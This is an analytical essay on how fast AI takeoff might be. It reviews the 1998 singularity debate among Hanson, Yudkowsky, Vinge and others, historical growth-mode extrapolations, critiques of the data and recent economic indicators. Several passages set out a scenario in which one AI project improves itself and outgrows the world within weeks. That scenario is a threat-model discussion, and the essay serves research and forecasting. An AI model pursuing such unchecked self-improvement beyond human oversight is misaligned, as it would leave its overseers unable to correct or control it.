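Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, because facts about AI and cognitive science could settle it. He replied that humans are a poor test. Genes lay down the brain's architecture and the brain cannot rewrite it, so no human has ever been in the loop of self-improvement that an AI would be in. An AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and precision, which would make it a much better programmer than the people who wrote it. He conceded that nearly all humans have about the same level of intelligence, that this might mark a bottleneck where any mind would get stuck, and that it was a reasonable guess for where AIs would stall.

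Yudkowsky was less cautious on the list. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years. He expected the singularity between one hour and one year after that. This forecast rested on his opinion of a program that nobody had written, but it was probably the most definite estimate of takeoff length anyone offered in the exchange.

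Hanson objected to the loop itself. He asked readers to imagine an engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter, over and over. If intelligence simply multiplies the engineer's productivity, and the job never gets harder, intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. If the first gain takes a week, each later one takes about 1% less time than the one before, and the total is 101 weeks. But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first. If each gain takes 1% more work than the last, every gain takes a week, and intelligence doubles about every 70 weeks while this pattern holds. If each takes 2% more work, the first doubling takes about 100 weeks and the next about 200. A difference of one or two percentage points in how quickly the work gets harder therefore determines whether growth explodes or slows down. Economists' models of research express this condition more generally.

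Hanson drew on several fields for evidence that the work does get harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of extra schooling eventually declines. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for most of a century, but the rise had not sped up. Computers had made engineers much more capable, yet Moore's law had continued at its earlier pace, so their design problems must have become harder at about the same rate.

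Yudkowsky could fairly answer that pupils, factory workers and people taking IQ tests don't redesign their own minds. Moore's law is a better comparison, because engineers do use each generation of chips to design the next. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, described that loop on the list and saw no reason why it should produce explosive rather than ordinary exponential growth. But human engineers still did the creative work, and their brains ran no faster than before. Moore's law illustrates how one slow part can hold back such a loop, but gives no evidence about what would happen once that part speeds up too.

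Hanson also challenged Yudkowsky's older argument that machine researchers would keep halving the time computers take to double in speed. He said that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in the doubling time, and that no one would expect the doubling time to halve if the number of hardware researchers doubled the following year. Yudkowsky did not defend the argument.

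### A few large insights or many small ones

The two then argued about whether progress in AI depends on a handful of deep insights or thousands of small ones. One project could leap ahead by finding the last of a few deep insights, but progress that depends on thousands of small ones should be gradual and hard for a single group to monopolise.

Yudkowsky held that the history of AI consisted of a few big wins among many useless failures. Hanson replied that half a dozen insights would fit on one short page, and that if Yudkowsky were right, anyone who understood the page should be nearly as good at AI as an expert. But experts need years of reading and practice, which suggests that most of their knowledge consists of small pieces built up over time. Hanson added that Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko was on Yudkowsky's list of big wins, had concluded that researchers had found most of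 the big ideas. Lenat had moved on to Cyc, a project to enter very large numbers of everyday facts into a computer by hand.

Yudkowsky, who wrote the page, summed up five advances in a sentence each, including neural networks, which capture a pattern in many small trainable elements so that nobody has to program it explicitly. He pointed out that general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. He thought Lenat was wrong because Cyc had failed its major goals, which meant that Lenat had succeeded with one large insight and then failed with many small ones. Peter McCluskey objected that research on neural networks had begun in the 1940s and that it was still hard to prove the networks had helped.

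Neural networks have since become the basis of almost all advanced AI, so Yudkowsky was right about at least one approach and McCluskey's doubt now looks mistaken. But the sentence on Yudkowsky's page did not produce a leap. Neural networks needed decades of cheaper hardware, more data and a long series of improvements in training, which is closer to what Hanson expected. John Clark had meanwhile asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but machines started finding them astronomically faster, which would make the size of each insight matter less. Hanson answered that he would first have to hear why the rate should rise that much.

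They also disagreed about prehistory. Yudkowsky saw the appearance of modern humans as a sharp event after long stability. Hanson accepted that there had been breakthroughs, but said they had raised the rate of growth, not the level. The number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, had not multiplied by a hundred in a few years, he said. Yudkowsky thought this irrelevant because, although evolution had made people smarter and their intelligence had enlarged culture and population, that intelligence had never sped up evolution. An AI that rewrote itself, he argued, would use its intelligence to increase that intelligence further.

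The argument continued after the official discussion ended. At the end of September, Hanson proposed a simple model in which an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. A better AI can test and carry out ideas sooner, but it will have used up the easiest and most promising ones. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *AI big wins* that Hanson had the wrong timescale, and that any given AI would either reach its full potential within a few hours or get stuck in a run that would take centuries to finish.

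On that view, people would see human programmers build a series of AIs over the years, each of which quickly reaches its limit, until one keeps improving. The view is coherent but hard to test in advance, because both Yudkowsky and his critics would expect a long series of stalled AIs before any such AI appeared.

### From a smarter machine to a changed world

More found it even less likely that a superintelligence would change everything within weeks. He argued that it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would also have to wait for experimental results, and physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology already existed. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", at a pace that depended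 on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He thought a few would make little difference to the whole economy.

More did not say how fast a surge would be, but he allowed that large improvements in intelligence might take only years. In 2005, Vinge described a soft takeoff as also taking years, so a surge at the fast end of More's range would be much the same as Vinge's soft takeoff.

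Hanson also distinguished a gain in intelligence from a gain in the growth rate. If AI made engineering ten times cheaper, and engineering accounted for 5% of all costs, total output would rise by about 5%. An economy growing at 3% a year would have reached that level in less than two years anyway, and after the gain it would return to 3% growth. An explosion would require a series of such gains at ever shorter intervals. He granted that larger economies may grow faster, so a one-time gain could speed up growth a little. But that process had been going on for millennia, and by itself it suggested only the gradual acceleration already visible in the historical record, which he analysed in separate papers.

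Vinge answered More's point about speed by referring him to his reply to Bostrom. Hanson noted that this reply mostly repeated a paragraph from the 1993 essay, which he paraphrased as the claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that growth had sped up enormously during the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. He added that growth had hardly changed over the last century, even though computers had become enormously faster.

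Hal Finney, a programmer and regular contributor to the list, thought that computers might have been too small a part of the world's thinking power to have a visible effect on growth. Suppose, for example, that in some year all computers together have a thousandth of the thinking power of humanity, and that this doubles every two years. After ten years, the total for people and computers has risen by only 3%. After twenty years it has doubled, and after thirty it is nearly 34 times what it was. Hardware could thus improve for decades before it visibly affected growth, so Hanson's second observation would not be evidence against a later acceleration.

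Hanson replied that, on the same numbers, the total would double only about every two years even when computers did nearly all the thinking, and he doubted that this was fast enough for Vinge's singularity. Growth would be about 41% a year, more than ten times the normal rate, but it would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's later test. Finney's argument leads to a hard takeoff only if the computers also shorten their own doubling time, which was the point in dispute. Finney also suspected that economic growth was the wrong measure, since laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson said this had always been true of economic growth.

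Anders Sandberg, then one of the best-known writers on the list, asked whether one group could get far ahead of everyone else. An advantage in technology helps its owners acquire the next technology early, which can widen gaps, while trade, publication and imitation narrow them. Advanced projects also need specialists in more fields than a small group can cover, and a group that hired all the specialists it lacked would no longer be small. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. His argument was specifically against a local takeoff, and it assumed that the specialists would be people, whom a project would not need to recruit if it could copy an AI specialist in every field.

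Benford objected that a physicist can make any singularity non-singular by adding a simple "resistive term", because nothing works perfectly. For example, subtracting cy³ from the hyperbolic equation dy/dt = ky² makes growth stop at y = k/c. If c is a thousandth of k, the limit is 1,000. With k at 10% a year and y starting at 1, y takes about nine years to reach 10 and then only about one more to reach 500. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and said he had never meant otherwise. This concession did little to weaken his argument, because a resistance that removes the infinity can still leave an extremely abrupt takeoff, as it does in this example.

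### The trend that is about to peak

Alexander Chislenko, who worked on AI and online communities, doubted the trend lines. He wrote that forecasters had once extrapolated the growth of population, then energy use, then space travel. The first two slowed down, and everyone turned to computer memory and speed before the third had time to slow. He thought people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because that is when it is growing most impressively. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He also argued that a program that can imitate a small insect would amount to "a lot of very fast insects" if given a million times the speed and memory, so more computing would not necessarily bring more intelligence.

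Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing was a special case because, unlike population and energy, it had a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. Later events partly support both Vinge and Chislenko. Processor clock speed, one of the trends people were watching in 1998, stopped rising rapidly in the mid-2000s, but the computing available for AI kept growing because manufacturers made chips that do many calculations at once. Sandberg had described almost this possibility in his comment, writing that if smaller components arrived late, the pressure behind Moore's law might lead to massively parallel machines instead. Chislenko's warning works best against a forecast that depends on one narrow measure. It can't show when a particular trend will end, and someone who had applied it to computing in 1998 would have expected the end decades too early.

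### Vinge's odds

In his reply to More, Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity was never going to happen. He thought the most likely explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a rule that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. He brought the rule up again in 2005. In the world he imagined, attempts to build very large systems keep failing, and people remember the year 2000 bug, a fault in how old programs stored dates, as the first famous example. Vinge admitted that his rule was "a bungle" as stated, because he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

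On 15 September Vinge ranked the possible outcomes from most to least probable:

1. A very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution", meaning intelligence that develops in networks of many small processes.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with Metaman, a gradual merging of humanity and its machines into one superorganism.

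Vinge expected Metaman to be a gentle takeoff. An audience member at a 1982 AI conference had even told him that it happened centuries ago. He thought intelligence amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive.

Vinge's order is odd for a forecast, with the most abrupt outcome first, no singularity second, and the gradual outcomes below both. It makes sense if everything depends on whether people can find a way to build systems too complex to design by hand. If they can, the hardware will already be available, but if they can't, faster hardware won't help. He gave no probabilities, so he could have put a very hard takeoff at 30% or 80%, and nobody can score him on it. He didn't put much weight on the list himself, and introduced it by saying that betting was "really foolish now".

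### Analogies and designs

Hanson had wanted Vinge to develop and defend the claim about timing. By 11 September, he would have settled for a consensus that Vinge had not supported it with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong thing to ask for. He believed Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test. In his view, someone had to turn it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. People could then argue about how a particular AI would behave, whereas arguments by analogy would never end. He also saw no reason why Vinge had to do this work, because he saw the singularity as an event that would happen to the Earth and Vinge as merely the person who had noticed it.

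On 17 September Hanson asked Yudkowsky which past cases of growing intelligence he would accept as relevant: the evolution of life, economic growth, animal learning, the progress of science, or the history of computer programs. If he accepted none, Hanson wanted to know what his theory was, whether anyone else used it, and what evidence could support it. Yudkowsky answered, "None, of course." He considered all analogies worthless, including those in favour of a singularity. His hypothesis was that an intelligence somewhat above the human level would move very quickly to billions of times human intelligence. He wrote that the reasons for believing this were accessible only to people with the technical knowledge.

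This answer left Hanson with little to examine, because Yudkowsky's theory described a program that did not exist. Yudkowsky said the theory was advanced enough to disprove other people's ideas but not to prove its own. For the next step, in which the AI builds vastly more computing power, he relied on the word of Eric Drexler, the main theorist of nanotechnology. Readers had no observations against which to check either claim. Hanson could check each of his analogies against data, but the data could not show whether schooling or economic growth resembles an AI rewriting itself.

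Hanson and Yudkowsky were forecasting different things. Hanson defined explosive growth as a sudden, very rapid rise in the growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky said he did not know or care about economic growth; he was predicting the creation of a superintelligence. Both could have been right, since a machine might become superintelligent in a week while the economy took years to respond, as More had suggested. Neither proposed a measurement that would distinguish between their views, and most of their disagreement about speed remained after the exchange.

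On 18 September, Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible in which the singularity reveals itself to each man according to his profession. Vinge the mathematician sees models break down, Drexler sees control over matter, and Hanson the economist sees a rapid but knowable change like earlier ones. More had made a similar point seriously when he wrote that a computer scientist can believe in a world transformed overnight more easily than an economist can. If occupation predicts opinion this well, the evidence they shared probably had little influence on their views.

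Hanson had given up on his original plan two days before. He wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast things would then move, but he kept them out of the concept and would not elaborate on or defend them. Hanson compared him with Drexler, who he said also held dramatic views on timing in private and had not defended them in public.

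The complaint was mostly fair. Vinge treated his ideas as scenarios, useful for deciding what to watch for and which strategies were safest, and he warned that the ones in his replies were not all consistent with each other. Scenarios used in that way don't need proof. But he had also told More that he expected the transition to be superfast, and his only support for that was the analogy with evolution. He did acknowledge his own bias, saying that he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and pointing out that many successful ideologies had persuaded people by calling the same thing both good and inevitable.

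### Vinge's warning signs in 2026

Scenarios let Vinge list, in his replies, signs that would show whether the world was heading for a singularity or for Murphy's Counterpoint. The others had no such list. The signs are much less useful for judging takeoff speed, since most of them could appear before a soft takeoff as easily as before a hard one.

He considered a change in how people build software the most important sign. If software development remained a branch of engineering, with deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If builders of very powerful systems turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches, he thought the singularity was likely. He said that in ten or fifteen years, between 2008 and 2013, animal or at least biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems. He even expected people to trust such systems with their lives, as they had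 long trusted dogs.

This has happened roughly on time. Neural networks began to win the main image recognition competitions in 2012. The leading AI systems of 2026 are networks that developers train on data instead of specifying their behaviour line by line, and they can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers study them much as biologists study organisms, by probing and dissecting them to learn what the parts do. Neural networks also help to drive cars on public roads. The software around these networks is still conventionally engineered, but Vinge's second outcome, in which people never get beyond conventional engineering, now looks very unlikely.

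Continuing disasters in large software projects would instead be evidence for Murphy's Counterpoint, though Vinge considered this a weak sign because some projects would fail in any case. Large projects do still fail. Canada's federal payroll system, for example, went live in 2016 and paid many thousands of public servants too much, too little or nothing at all. But AI companies routinely keep tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks to train one model, which is the kind of coordination Vinge feared might prove impossible.

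On many tests, an AI model's score rises by a roughly constant amount each time its developers multiply the computing power used to train it by the same factor. Vinge associated this logarithmic relation with a world in which progress stalls, but progress has continued. This is partly because developers have kept increasing the computing power and finding more efficient methods, and partly because equal gains in score can differ greatly in what they make possible. A gain that is small on the test may still be enough to let a program do a job unaided.

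Vinge's labour-market sign was "true, persistent technological unemployment", as distinct from jobs moving to new sectors. By late 2026, no clear case had emerged across a whole economy. AI has taken over a large share of some tasks, especially programming, but economists still disagree about how many jobs it has permanently eliminated. It takes years of data to tell a lasting loss of work from a move between sectors, and in a hard takeoff the data would come too late to serve as a warning.

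Vinge also expected that, if the singularity was really developing, the most effective research organisations would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. This has partly happened. AI systems write much of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, but these companies still compete fiercely for human researchers. Of all Vinge's signs, this one is the most informative about speed, because an AI that can replace scarce researchers can also speed up the work that produces its successor. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how much faster that work would go.

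## Extrapolating from the history of economic growth

Robin Hanson based his forecast on the history of economic growth rather than on how an AI might rewrite itself. World economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice, and he asked what another similar speed-up would look like. He finished the first version of his paper on 11 September 1998, during the exchange over Vinge's singularity. Eighteen months later, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), he told a mailing list that he now "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century.

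### From ancient populations to the next doubling time

The method starts with estimates of world output. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it back to the year 1. For earlier times, economists work mostly from population. Through most of history, better technology led to more people but hardly any rise in living standards, so population is a rough guide to output. Brad DeLong used this approach to extend the series to one million BC, adjusting income per head according to how fast the population was growing. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) replaced DeLong's oldest population figures with newer estimates and started at two million BC, for a total of 54 data points.

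The next step is to fit a curve. Hanson described history as a series of growth modes, eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady interval. He also needed a rule for how one mode gives way to the next. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, he combined them as

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is a simple sum. The switch is abrupt when a is large and very gradual when a is near zero. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson attributed the difference to farmers competing with hunters for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

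| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140-fold |

Hanson included the growth of brains only for reference, since it isn't economic growth. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is shorter than the economy's actual doubling time when he wrote, which was about 15 years, because on this curve the change from farming to industry was still only about half complete.

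Hanson then divided the industrial economy's doubling time by each of the three earlier speedup factors. If the next growth mode is faster than industry by one of these factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

Hanson estimated when the new mode would arrive by counting doublings of output. It doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. By 2000 it had already doubled more than nine times under industry, so by this measure the next mode was late. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the change would come around 2072. He also described a possible transition that first became noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

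### The 2008 version

Hanson gave the argument in round numbers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. The hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold in the first transition and 60-fold in the second. Another speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between about 22 days and three months.

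The article, however, puts the next doubling time at "a week to a month". Hanson doesn't explain the difference, but he probably still had the older paper's 6.3 years in mind, since dividing that by 250 and by 60 gives 9 and 38 days.

For takeoff speed, the length of the transition matters as much as the growth rate that follows. Hanson pointed out that the transition to farming took a few thousand years and the transition to industry a few centuries, in each case much less time than the previous economy took to double. By that rule, the next transition should take well under 15 years, the current doubling time. He calculated that if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable change and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

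The historical pattern doesn't identify a cause, so Hanson argued for machine intelligence by elimination. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would raise total output only slightly. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a technology that replaced human labour would affect nearly every part of the economy. Hanson thought machines would only have to match people on most mental tasks, not surpass them.

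### The same economist, a century later

Hanson (1998) announced an early form of the growth-modes idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* on 5 June 1998. He expected a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. But another forecast he published that month put fast growth about 150 years away.

In that second paper, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, treated growth as the outcome of a market for capital. Technology determines which investment projects are possible, and human patience determines how much people will invest in them. In simplified form the model is

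r = p + g

g + n = sA

r = iA

Here r is the rate of return, p the rate at which people discount the future (about 3% a year), g the growth of consumption per person and n the growth of population. The share of capital that goes into making more capital is s, A is how fast that capital grows, and i is the fraction of the return that the investor keeps. Writing σ for s/i, the equations combine to give

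g = (σp − n)/(1 − σ)

In 1995 population was growing at 1.4% a year and consumption per person at 2%, which corresponds to σ = 68%. With the same p and n, growth would be 13% a year at σ = 90% and 157% at σ = 99%. Hanson estimated that σ had been 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825 and 50% in 1905. If σ keeps rising at that pace, it will get close to 100% around 2150.

A new technology could bring the date forward only if it raised the return on the worst project that anyone still thinks worth funding. Better returns on the best projects would not be enough, because competitors start a promising project as soon as it is barely profitable, and this race uses up the extra gain. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. Even if electricity cost almost nothing to produce, Hanson wrote, consumers would still pay for its transport, which makes up most of the price. He found it hard to see how any single technology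 could meet these conditions.

The two forecasts differ by about a century because they extend different historical regularities, and Hanson had only about four data points for each. They do not strictly contradict each other, since the capital paper allows for an exceptional technology and the growth-modes paper does not specify the cause.

### One smooth curve

Others see the same history as a single accelerating curve instead of a series of separate modes. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Open Philanthropy interprets the date as a joke in its account of this work. World population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year.

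Paul Christiano interpreted the history of world output in a similar way. In his list of doublings since the year 0, based on DeLong's estimates, the first took 1,000 years and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of these ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer still on the same estimates. Christiano thought this slowdown was a weaker guide to the future than the long acceleration before it, and expected the economy to be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years. He sketched a path with successive doublings taking 10, 5, 2 and 1 years.

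That path is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output doubles within four years before it first doubles in a single year. Hanson's forecast, which people often call "slow", is probably a fast takeoff by the same test. If growth in the four years before the first annual doubling were 5%, 6%, 10% and 30%, for example, output would rise by only about 60% over that period. Christiano and Hanson used much the same estimates of past output but fitted different curves to them.

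The most careful version of the smooth curve is by David Roodman. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assumed that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

The constant δ allows for steady decay or growth from other causes. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and output can become infinite in a finite time. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Because shocks affect later growth, the model gives a range of possible futures. The median year for infinite output is 2047, or between 2041 and 2060 with other choices of data.

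A rough check gives a similar answer. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If each later doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before, the remaining doublings take about 13, 9, 6 years and so on, for a total of about 41 years, ending in 2060. Roodman's preferred date is earlier mainly because growth since 1960 has been slower than his curve implies, and the curve has growth catching up.

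Roodman took the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the finite supply of usable energy. In one of his simulations, growth depletes natural resources, and output shoots up and then collapses to zero. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than its record over the last two centuries suggests.

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, gives a plausible explanation for the slowdown. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke after about 1880, when people in richer countries had fewer children as output rose. AI could restore it if extra output went into building more AI systems that could do research. This explanation reconciles the slowdown with the smooth curve, but only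 by adding a claim about what AI will be able to do, which the historical data can't support.

### How much of the data is guesswork

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough criticism of the historical record. It examines the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The best-known evidence for this claim is a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that growth certainly rose around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off jump explains the evidence at least as well as a long-standing trend.

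Small errors in early population estimates can greatly change the apparent growth rate. Suppose historians believe that a population grew 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500, doubling about every 1,140 years. If the population in the year 1 was actually 1.5 times their estimate, the doubling time was about 2,000 years, and much of the apparent acceleration since earlier millennia disappears. Roodman used an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for the year 1.

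Estimates of income are no more reliable. DeLong took a relation between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and applied it to the distant past. He estimated that income per head rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly, from $467 to $453.

Hanson's estimate for the hunting era rests on even less evidence. He started with about ten thousand people two million years ago, a figure that geneticists inferred from a population bottleneck. Roodman objected that this figure includes only the ancestors of people alive today, and others may have lived at the same time. Hanson's other early figure, half a million people, comes from a paper in which Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error. The land area and population density that the paper assumes multiply to nearly ten million people.

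Some of this makes little difference to the forecast. If the starting population was 100,000 rather than 10,000, the hunting economy doubled about every 370,000 years, and growth sped up about 400-fold with farming, compared with Hanson's figure of 250. The next doubling time would still be days or weeks.

Christiano accepted in the comments that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. But he argued that dropping them does little to support separate growth modes, because growth since 1500, the period with the best data, has accelerated more smoothly than three exponentials would suggest. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman replied that he thought Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above zero leads to infinity in finite time. He granted that growth may well speed up in separate episodes, but noted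 that these can also reach infinity. For example, if each mode lasts nine doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before, the industrial mode lasts 135 years, the next 16 months and the one after that five days.

### Two transitions and many curves

Even with perfect data, forecasters would have only two transitions between human economies to extrapolate from. If the speed-ups of 60-fold and 250-fold are random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 80% prediction range for the next one is about 3-fold to 5,500-fold. The economy would then take between one day and five and a half years to double. This range also assumes that there will be another transition and that it will resemble the earlier ones.

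Still, the method would have done fairly well once before. A forecaster in 1700 who knew of one earlier 250-fold speed-up would have divided the 900-year doubling time by 250 and predicted a new one of 3.6 years. The actual figure of about 15 years is four times longer, but far closer to that prediction than to 900. But Hanson picked the growth modes with hindsight, and a forecaster in 1700 might have chosen writing or cities as the important earlier changes.

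Hanson tested the method using only data up to 1900. The blended curve gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but predicted that industry would come to dominate in 2060, 40 years later than with the full data. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that the method was less reliable for dates than for growth rates.

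Output has also grown more slowly since then than Hanson's preferred curve predicted, roughly doubling between 2000 and 2019 instead of growing about 2.7-fold. Including the allowance DeLong's series makes for better and more varied products raises actual growth only to about 2.3-fold. The forecast of one to two weeks starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which therefore looks too short.

The choice of curve affects the forecast most. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, and its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the blended curve. But the sum includes an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which splits the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups. With this curve, the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. A simple hyperbola fitted much worse, with an error of 10%, but it has only two or three parameters,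 while Hanson's curves have eight.

Some interpretations of the historical record don't predict explosive growth. Korotayev, who also finds a hyperbolic pattern in the past, thinks the point where the curve would become infinite marks the start of a long slowdown. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that this linear model also matches professional forecasts better than an exponential model does.

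| Curve | Source | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Three blended exponentials | Hanson | Output doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Sum of four exponentials | Hanson | Output doubles every 18 days to 4 years |
| Hyperbola with random shocks | Roodman | Explosive growth, median year 2047 |
| Hyperbola past its turning point | Korotayev | A long slowdown |
| Straight lines with breaks | Philippon | Equal productivity gains until another break |

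### Looking for an approaching singularity

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy would look like if explosive growth were on its way. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, whether one occurs depends on how easily firms can replace labour with computers and software, which he called information capital. If substitution is easy (an elasticity of substitution above 1), cheaper computing takes over more of production and growth keeps speeding up. If it is hard, labour remains a bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

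Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. Only two were positive, and when he extrapolated those trends, the singularity was about a century or more away, so he concluded that it was not near. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Hanson agreed that the evidence counted against this model and called the paper a good standard for future work. He also pointed out that other models of a singularity were possible.

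In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab began publishing regular indicators of AI's effect on the economy. One set, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds measures such as interest rates and electricity generation.

| Nordhaus's test | Result in 2017 | Stanford result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as hard to measure |
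| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share is rising | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Statistics miss fast productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now as hard to measure |

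Of the 12 Stanford indicators, six were neutral, four showed mild evidence of a transformation and two showed strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall. It compares recent values with what it would expect if each trend had gone flat in 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace can be rated strong. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing trends of this kind, which makes them weaker evidence than their rating suggests. Growth in output and productivity, where an explosion would have to appear, had stayed within its recent range.

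These tests would give decades of warning if growth sped up as it does in Nordhaus's simulation. They would be much less useful if AI first improved quickly inside a few laboratories, because the economy's capital share would hardly change until companies adopted the new systems.

### From the world economy to one project

Economic history shows that growth can speed up a great deal. Even Garfinkel, the sharpest critic of the historical record discussed here, doesn't dispute the acceleration around the industrial revolution, so we can't assume that growth will always stay at a few per cent a year. But the historical estimates are all totals for the whole world's output, and most of the early ones are centuries apart.

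A hard takeoff inside one project could be nearly over before it appeared in annual statistics on world output. Suppose an AI project produces a ten-thousandth of world output, about $10 billion a year, and doubles its production every week. The project would take almost seven weeks to reach 1% of world output and another seven to match the rest of the world. The annual statistics would show little until the year was over.

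In Hanson's account, farming communities grew at their new, faster rate for millennia before they dominated the world economy, so a new growth mode can start in a small part of the economy. But many separate communities farmed, and the method spread between them, whereas Yudkowsky claimed in 1998 that a single program might improve itself within hours. Estimates of Neolithic or Roman output are not evidence for or against his claim.

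## Arguing from human evolution and past inventions

Figures for world output can't show what might happen inside a single project, so forecasters have also looked for cases in which ability rose suddenly. Most argue from human evolution or from inventions such as the aeroplane and the nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky called all analogies worthless in 1998 but later relied heavily on human evolution. He thought it showed how much ability a small change in design can add to minds in general.

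### Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave a detailed version of the argument, and it came up again when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff speed in an online chat. It has five steps:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards.
2. The brain changed modestly after that. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection could not have added very many genes in the time.
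3. Ability rose enormously. Humans have flown to the Moon, and no chimpanzees have got a tenth of the way there.
4. Natural selection is an inefficient designer. It works by random mutation without foresight, and it worked in much the same way throughout this period.
5. Small changes in design can therefore bring large and very general gains, and an AI that can redesign itself should find them much faster than natural selection did.

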